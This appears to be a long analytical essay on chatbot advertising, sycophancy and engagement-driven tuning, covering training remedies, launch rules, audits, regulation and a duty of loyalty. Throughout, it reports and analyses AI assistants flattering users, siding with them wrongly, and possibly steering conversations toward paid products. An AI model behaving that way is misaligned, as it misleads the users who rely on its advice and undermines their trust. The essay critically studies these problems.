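ChatGPT could start promoting products without anyone telling it to. If OpenAI tested two versions and kept the one that earned more, it might choose the version that mentioned products more often, much as it chose a flattering version in 2025. Separate code for ads wouldn't prevent this unless the company also kept ad revenue out of its decisions about which model to release, and it has not published a rule that specifically requires this.

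Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Digiday that the difficulty is "what advertising looks like in an advice system". A newspaper can keep its sales staff separate from its newsroom, and readers can compare its reviews with those in other papers. But few people use a second chatbot to check whether the first steered the conversation away from their question.

### Using what people confide

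OpenAI already chooses ads based on a user's current chat and, if personalization is on, past chats, memories and earlier reactions to ads. Users can turn personalization off and delete their ad data.

OpenAI's rules prohibit ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. It also doesn't show ads to users it knows or predicts are under 18. SE Ranking found ads beside prompts about relationships and about news and politics, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its rules. OpenAI doesn't list relationships among its examples of sensitive topics, and a question about the news isn't always political. Still, a person asking about a failing marriage may be as vulnerable as one asking about depression.

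The rule also applies to the conversation rather than the advertiser, so companies in sensitive fields can still advertise. OpenAI has promoted a finding that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less to win customers through ChatGPT than through paid search. A weight-loss ad could presumably appear under a question about recipes. Some users would welcome it, but it might harm someone with an eating disorder.

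In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, except in some places such as the European Union and Britain. Meta gives the example that someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for boots. The company says it doesn't base ads on conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation. When Meta announced the change, the only way to opt out was to not use Meta AI.

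Under this policy, the feed directly uses information that people share with an assistant because they trust it. Users may also find this harder to notice than advertising inside a chat. An ad under a ChatGPT answer is visibly connected to the chat, but someone who sees an ad for boots on Instagram three days later may not remember mentioning a hike.

There is little evidence about how targeting chatbot ads based on private disclosures affects trust. In *Ads that Talk Back*, the use of conversation history was one reason people objected to chatbot ads, but the experiment didn't compare ads based on private disclosures with ads based only on the current question.

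### Google, Anthropic and the others

*ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Google said in January it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app. That statement leaves Google free to add them later. Google has less need for ads in Gemini because it can sell them around the AI answers in its search engine. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026) reports that Google places ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode, that Microsoft places them in Copilot, and that Perplexity has given up advertising.

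Anthropic said in February that it would keep Claude free of ads and sponsored links, and wouldn't let advertisers influence its answers. It argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would create pressure to make people use Claude more. It also ran a Super Bowl commercial mocking chatbot ads, which Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026) calls a swipe at OpenAI. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, called the commercial dishonest because it showed ads inside answers, which OpenAI had ruled out.

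Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, so it gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would. It has not ruled out ads permanently, and has said only that it would explain its reasons if it changed its policy. OpenAI's shift since Altman called ads a last resort shows how quickly a company's position can change when it needs money.

### What happened with search ads

Search engine ads are a closer precedent for ads in ChatGPT than social media ads are, since they also respond to a question and appear beside an answer that advertisers aren't supposed to influence.

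In 1998, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be biased toward advertisers and against the needs of users. Google began selling search ads two years later, but kept paid links separate from ordinary results.

People still trust search much more than social media for news, even though both carry ads, so advertising alone doesn't seem to destroy trust. Search may have kept people's trust because its ads match what users are looking for, or because users can easily compare the ordinary results with the paid ones. People may also trust search partly because they don't notice the ads.

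In 2002 the US Federal Trade Commission told search companies to distinguish paid results clearly. In 2013 it wrote to them again, saying that their shading and labels had become harder to see. A company can follow its own rule of labeling every ad and still earn more by making the labels fainter.

Google's separation of search from advertising also came under pressure. In emails from 2019, disclosed in a US antitrust case, the head of search, Ben Gomes, complained that his team was getting too involved with ads after colleagues pushed for more searches to meet revenue targets. Google says its advertising doesn't affect its ordinary results, and the emails don't show otherwise. They do show how staff who are supposed to be independent of revenue targets can be pressed to help meet them.

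Advertising is riskier in assistants than in search engines because an assistant usually gives one answer, while a search page shows results from several websites. Conversations also reveal more about users, such as their budgets and worries, than a few keywords do. However, people seem to ignore most ChatGPT ads. The State of Brand compares their click rate of 0.91% with about 6.4% for Google search ads, though the figures come from different advertisers and ChatGPT's ad format was new.

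### Who pays for free access?

The best argument for ads is that they pay for access for people who can't afford a subscription. About one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users pays for it. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, argued that ads would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits. The venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, similarly argues that a free service for a billion people needs income besides subscriptions.

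Advertising can fund free access to chatbots. A student in Lagos who gets free tutoring may reasonably accept an ad for headphones below the answer, and an ad-free product she couldn't afford would not help her. Without ads, she might be limited to a weaker model or five questions a day.

So far, ads pay for little of the free access to ChatGPT. Annualized ad revenue of $1 billion is less than $1 for each of its more than one billion weekly users. Meta's ad revenue was about $17 per daily user in the third quarter alone. Weekly and daily users aren't quite comparable, but the gap is large enough that there could be strong pressure to add more ads or make them more effective. Investors and paying customers covered the cost of free access for more than three years before ChatGPT had any ads.

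People on the more expensive plans don't see ads, while people on the Free plan can avoid them only by accepting fewer messages. Those with the least money therefore see the most advertising, and may be hurt most by a bad purchase.

In March, OpenAI reported that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", and in August it said its measures of trust had remained strong. It hasn't published those measures, and trust could have fallen among people who saw many ads, or saw one at a bad moment, even if the average didn't change. The company could resolve much of this uncertainty by keeping a randomly chosen group of free users without ads for a year, then publishing how much users with and without ads trusted ChatGPT and how often they followed its advice.

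## What could stop assistants from repeating social media's course?

Makers of assistants can test a model before they release it and can change it for everyone at once, which gives them more control over what people see than social media companies have ever had. But they have little reason to use that control when fewer users return to a safer version. The most promising remedies change what companies reward and let outsiders check the results. Several new laws attempt this, though mostly to protect children.

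The clearest lesson from feeds is that a system's behavior depends on what it is tuned for. In *Three Lessons from the Social Media Era for the Age of AI*, Gürsun argues that assistants tuned for satisfaction or subscription renewals could drift toward whatever raises those measures, as feeds tuned for engagement did. The paper is an opinion piece, but OpenAI's release of a version of GPT-4o that flattered users fits its argument well.

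### Overseeing private conversations

| | Feed | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | Public posts, though not each user's selection | Very little, unless users share their chats |
| Testing before release | Hard, because results depend on what millions of people post | Easier, because testers can give every version the same prompts |
| Correcting a fault | The platform can change the ranking, but the posts and followed accounts remain | The company can change or replace the model |
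| Who can object | Other users, in public | Usually only the user |

Researchers who studied X could collect people's feeds with a browser extension, and most of the posts were public. Studying real conversations with an assistant requires users to share their private chats, as 38 students did for Jain and colleagues.

Testers can put thousands of questions to a model before the public sees it, and they can have another model play a persistent user, as Pulipaka and colleagues did. Nobody can fully test a feed in a laboratory, because its contents don't exist until people post them.

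Central control has drawbacks too. One bad update can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day, and a company can't recall a model that people have downloaded to their own computers. Tests may also miss sycophancy that users experience, since memory, long conversations and the interface all affect it.

### Changing what training rewards

If flattery comes partly from quick ratings, one remedy is to ask users for ratings later. A tenant might give a thumbs-up to a confident letter that an assistant drafted to her landlord, then learn a month later that it cited the wrong law. A rating she gave at that point would be more useful for training than her first.

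In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested a shortcut to delayed ratings. Raters judged a model's advice only after seeing a simulation of what might happen if a user followed it. In tests on shopping, restaurants and online courses, models trained on these ratings served users' goals better than models trained on immediate ratings. But the settings were simple, and a shopper can easily see whether a product has the promised features. With personal advice, hindsight may not change the rating, since a man whose assistant told him he was right to skip his sister's wedding may still agree a month later. Few people would also answer a delayed survey, and those who did might not be typical.

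Another approach is to make raters think harder, for example by having them check a claim or consider the other person's side before choosing. Small improvements could matter a lot, because tuning can magnify a slight preference. In the earlier example, raters chose the flattering answer 55% of the time, and strong tuning (β = 0.1) raised its share from 50% to 88%. If more careful raters chose it 52% of the time, the same tuning would raise its share to only 69%.

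A company can also subtract a penalty when an answer endorses something false:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × s

Here s is 1 if the answer endorses a false claim and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. In the same example, the flattering answer leads by about 0.20 in reward. A penalty of 0.20 cancels this lead, so the share of flattering answers stays at 50%. A penalty of 0.40 cuts the share to about 12%. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty of this kind, just large enough to stop tuning from making a model more sycophantic.

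It is hard to decide when s should be 1. Software can check an answer about the capital of Australia, but it can't tell who was to blame for a family quarrel. A penalty on all agreement would punish the assistant even when the user is right. It could also make replies colder, though Pulipaka and colleagues mostly avoided that by asking for both accuracy and warmth.

A company may also lose users by fixing the problem. People trusted Naveed and Fain's accurate assistant less than the ordinary one. Better training methods don't help if managers then release whichever version people like most.

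### Writing the rules down

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave, and both say the models should not be sycophantic. Anthropic's also says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return to it because it does them good. The companies use these documents in training, and anyone can compare them with how the models behave.

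Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec already warned against sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. A company can also rewrite its own rules.

An AI company's published rules may matter more as promises to the public, because US consumer law prohibits companies from deceiving customers. The New Mexico verdict against Facebook depended on what the company had told the public. If an AI company says its assistant doesn't flatter people but its own tests show that it does, a regulator has a specific claim to investigate. But lawyers may respond by making the rules vaguer.

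### Deciding what to release

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block releases over bad behavior even when A/B tests looked good. Under a strict version of that promise, a model would first have to pass tests of sycophancy and users' well-being, and the company would compare how often users return only among the models that passed.

| Candidate | Sycophantic failures (limit 10%) | Users who return the next week |
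|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 47.0% |
| B | 14% | 49.0% |
| C | 8% | 47.5% |

A company that chose by return rate would release B, but under the launch rule it would release C. The same rule could keep advertising revenue out of the decision.

Well-being is harder to test because serious harm is rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version raised this to 0.10%, the company would need about 148,000 users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Few universities could run such a test, but OpenAI could do it with a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users.

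That calculation assumes the software reading the chats makes no mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one healthy user in 200, there would be about seven false alarms for every real case, and the test would need roughly a million users on each version. The test would also expose people to a model that might harm them, so the company would need to try the model on simulated users first and stop the test early if warning signs increased.

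A company can waive a launch rule it wrote itself. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. Two months later, according to employees, it set a goal of raising daily users by 5%. These aims are compatible only if the company lets poor results on well-being tests override the growth target, and outsiders can't see whether it does. If companies published the test results for every major release, along with the limits they had set beforehand, outsiders could see when a company waived its rule.

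### Audits and access to data

An outside auditor could run the tests without depending on the company's sales. Public audits have changed products before. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that three companies' software for identifying gender from faces made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on other people. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year, the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit hadn't covered had higher error rates for the same group.

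Auditors of assistants have to look for patterns as well as check individual answers against known facts. The Collective Intelligence Project points out that current rules focus on false or harmful content in individual outputs, so they can miss an assistant that is too agreeable. An audit should therefore use long conversations, with memory turned on, in the version that ordinary people use. Auditors would also have to keep some prompts secret so that companies couldn't train their models to pass.

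A weak legal requirement can produce very few audits. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law let employers decide whether their tools were covered, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it.

Researchers also need data on how people use assistants, because a model can pass every test and still encourage some people to withdraw from their friends. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but it fits assistants poorly because it was designed for services that distribute or find other people's content.

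Privacy is the main objection to giving researchers access to chats. An academic researcher created the personality quiz behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. But researchers could answer many questions without reading anyone's chats. A company could report how often each version of its assistant flattered users, how long sessions lasted and whether heavy users later cut down. OpenAI already publishes topic counts from an automated classifier, so counting sycophantic replies should be technically possible.

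### Paying for an assistant and being able to leave

Subscriptions weaken the incentive to prolong conversations, but they don't remove the incentive to make people dependent. Netflix played the next episode automatically for years before it sold any advertising, and some companion apps charge a monthly fee for a relationship. A market based only on subscriptions would also exclude many people who can't pay, or give them a worse service.

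Portable memory would make it easier to leave an assistant. Someone who has spent two years telling an assistant about her health and work may stay with it after she stops trusting the company, because starting again elsewhere is tedious. If she could move her saved memories to a rival in a standard format, the company would have more reason to treat her well.

Portability has helped customers in other markets. The United States made toll-free phone numbers portable in 1993, and the economist Brian Viard found that prices for business phone services fell. EU law already gives people a right to take the data they have provided to a company, but generally not what the company has inferred about them. Users can also ask an assistant to write a summary to take elsewhere, as participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment did.

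Moving memories creates another copy of sensitive information, which a careless company could end up holding. More fundamentally, people may switch to an assistant that flatters them more, the kind most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose. Yet Project Liberty's *Five AI paradoxes* (2026) reports that 77% of people in the Collective Intelligence Project's research said AI should challenge inaccurate statements. Easier switching would favor honest assistants only if people chose the way they say they want to, and the experiment suggests that many wouldn't. Published sycophancy scores might help by showing people how much an assistant flatters its users before they choose one.

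### What the law requires

This table shows the main legal measures as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Whom it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | All users | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for minors | In force since January 2026 |
| California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Minors | Signed in September 2026; most duties start in July 2027 |
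| New York's S9051B | Minors | Signed in October 2026; starts in January 2027 |
| US Federal Trade Commission's companion inquiry | Mainly minors | Study opened in September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Everyone | In force since February 2025 |
| EU KIDS Act | Minors | Proposed in September 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | All consumers | Proposed in November 2026 |
| China's rules on human-like AI | All users, with extra rules for minors | In force since July 2026 |

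New York was the first US state to regulate companion chatbots and California the second (DLA Piper, 2025). New York's first law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. California's SB 243 has similar aims. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), it covers any chatbot able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with some exceptions such as customer service bots. It probably applies to some general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps.

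Adam's Law regulates design more extensively. Companies that allow children to use their chatbots will have to assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed version, publish a child safety policy and submit to independent audits. They will also have to turn off lasting memory for children by default. The risk assessment is close to the launch rule described above, but Eichen and Leong list the risks to assess as severe psychological harm, physical or financial harm, privacy intrusions and unlawful discrimination, so ordinary flattery may not count. According to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026), another bill in the same package limits chatbot sessions.

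A new New York law prohibits 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18, including flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The state attorney general can sue, and the penalties could include shutting the chatbot down. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave them (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). De Freitas and colleagues found similar tactics in companion apps.

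Critics object that the wording is too broad. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Telling a child that her essay has a strong opening could be flattery or good teaching. A company afraid of being sued might make its chatbot curt. Companies could also argue that the law violates freedom of speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but higher courts could disagree.

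Laws for children also affect adults' privacy, because companies have to find out who is a child. California will make companies determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York will require several ways of checking age, at least one without government identification, and will make companies delete the age data afterward.

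Federal regulators have moved more slowly. On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. Such orders let the FTC conduct a study without a specific law enforcement purpose (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The FTC does not appear to have published any findings. In autumn 2026 it also began a broader investigation of AI risks and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), but that investigation concerns safety incidents more than companionship.

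The states may get results sooner. In October, eight of them sued OpenAI, accusing it of violating consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. Lawsuits like those over social media could force companies to disclose internal tests, but such suits usually come after the harm.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot reply that takes a man's side in a quarrel probably doesn't meet this high legal threshold for harm, even if thousands of such replies damage his marriage.

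The proposed KIDS Act would apply to companion apps and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, sees two problems. The proposal doesn't expressly address training, where agreeable behavior can originate. It would also stop chatbots from reusing a minor's earlier conversations by default, so a chatbot could miss a child's suicidal remarks from the night before. The proposal therefore makes an exception for safety, but a company can't know in advance which conversations will matter.

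The Digital Fairness Act would protect adults too, by prohibiting every business with an online interface from designing it to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but it covers only online platforms. The European Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force.

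*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A company could therefore break the law by manipulating someone into chatting longer with a free assistant, even if that person never bought anything. Article 17 would also make companies provide an off switch for features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions. A leaked draft included AI that prolongs use by simulating a relationship, according to 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report published the day before the proposal.

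Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects the off switch to bring another round of confusing choices like cookie banners (*The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026). The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models. In its consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted this default. People who answer consultations tend to have strong views, so this doesn't show what most Europeans want.

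The think tank ITIF (2026) argues that "addictive design" is a made-up category and that no clinical evidence shows the listed features cause addiction. It says the Commission's definition might also cover books and television. This is a fair objection to the name but a weaker one to the off switch, because people can want to stop autoplay without being ill. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the two EU proposals are the first to use the term in their operative provisions, so courts would have no settled meaning to rely on.

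Five Chinese government bodies issued rules in April 2026 that took effect on July 15. The rules cover AI that simulates human personality and communication in "continuous emotional interactions", according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). They probably don't cover an assistant that only answers tax questions.

The Chinese rules come closest to banning sycophancy for adults. Just Security reports that providers may not cater to users excessively in ways that cause emotional dependence or addiction, or that damage users' real relationships. Providers also may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they must remind all users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe the draft as a significant expansion beyond China's early focus on controlling content. But the word "excessively"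 gives a lot of discretion to officials who also censor political speech. There is little public evidence yet on whether the rules have changed how much people depend on chatbots.

### A duty of loyalty

Lists of banned features go out of date, so some legal scholars prefer a general duty. Doctors and lawyers owe their clients loyalty because clients have to confide in experts whose work they can't easily judge. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has argued since 2014 that some online companies are in a similar position. He calls these companies "information fiduciaries" and says they should owe users duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty.

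In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed that a company should not be allowed to use people's data, or design its products, in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it. More specific rules for activities such as personalization would supplement this general duty.

A duty of loyalty to users arguably fits assistants better than feeds, because a feed has to serve users, advertisers and the people who post, whereas an assistant presents itself as one person's adviser. A companion app would breach the duty if it made a user feel guilty for saying goodbye, as would an assistant that recommended a mortgage because the lender had paid for the recommendation. A labelled ad below an independent answer might be acceptable, unless the company had chosen the ad by exploiting something the user had confided.

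Loyalty can also require disagreement. A loyal lawyer tells a client when his case is weak, and a loyal assistant would tell a man when his sister had reason to be hurt.

Lina Khan and David Pozen set out the main objections in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from practices that harm users. Unlike a doctor, who doesn't normally earn more by keeping patients in the waiting room, a platform earns advertising income by keeping people's attention. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty would make dominant companies look respectable and distract lawmakers from breaking them up or restricting their business models.

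Balkin responds to the first point that companies have to obey the law even when this costs shareholders money, so a statute could settle the conflict. That seems right. The second objection is more serious, but its strength depends on how an assistant makes money. It is weaker for a company funded by subscriptions and would grow stronger if OpenAI came anywhere near its goal of $100 billion in ad revenue.

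It is also unclear who should decide what a user's best interests are. An adult may want a chatbot that praises his poems, knowing that it isn't an honest critic. A court that called this disloyal would be overriding his choice. The duty would be easier to apply to conflicts of interest, where the company gains from bad advice, than to matters of taste. Enforcing it would still require evidence from private conversations, so it would work best alongside audits.

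### More trust, or better calibrated trust?

A company usually wants people to trust its assistant more, but the public benefits when people trust good answers and doubt bad ones. That can mean more trust or less. Some people avoid chatbots because they doubt the answers, and miss useful help with everyday questions. Others trust a chatbot's judgment about a quarrel after telling it only one side.

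A general disclaimer, such as "This assistant can make mistakes", gives the same warning under every answer. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong ones. An effective disclaimer might lower both rates to 70%. A specific warning would appear only on doubtful answers. Suppose it appears on 30 answers, half of them wrong, and the user accepts 40% of those 30 and 90% of the rest.

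| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 18 |
| General disclaimer | 56 | 14 |
| Specific warnings | 64.5 | 10.5 |

The general disclaimer prevents four mistakes but loses 16 good answers. The specific warnings prevent more mistakes and lose fewer good answers, but only because they usually appear in the right places.

There is some evidence that assistants can help people calibrate their trust by expressing doubt. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had an AI search tool answer medical questions. When the tool began answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers themselves. In Li and Aral's experiment, showing doubt also lowered trust, which is the right result for calibration when an answer is doubtful.

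There is a similar case for making assistants less human-like. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, warmth made people agree more with wrong answers, so reducing it could improve users' judgement. It would also deprive upset or isolated people of comfort, without making the answers more accurate. A reasonable compromise would be for assistants to remain courteous but stop claiming to have feelings, miss the user or be a friend.

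Reminders that a chatbot isn't human probably do less. Weizenbaum's secretary knew ELIZA was a program, and in Li and Aral's experiment, an AI label hardly changed trust. Most adults already know they are talking to a program, though reminders are still worthwhile for young children and anyone who has been deceived.

Break reminders affect how long people use an assistant but have little to do with whether they believe it. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, eight rounds of chat changed people's views of a conflict, long before a two-hour reminder would appear. The closest evidence on whether reminders make people stop comes from online gambling. Michael Auer and colleagues found in 2014 that a message after 1,000 consecutive slot machine games made about nine times as many gamblers stop at that point, though nearly everyone still carried on.

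A reminder about the conversation itself could calibrate users' trust better than a generic one. After an hour of discussing a user's marriage, an assistant could point out that it has heard only one side and suggest talking to someone who knows both people. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to one kind of reminder or the other, then asking them a month later what they had done and whether they regretted it.
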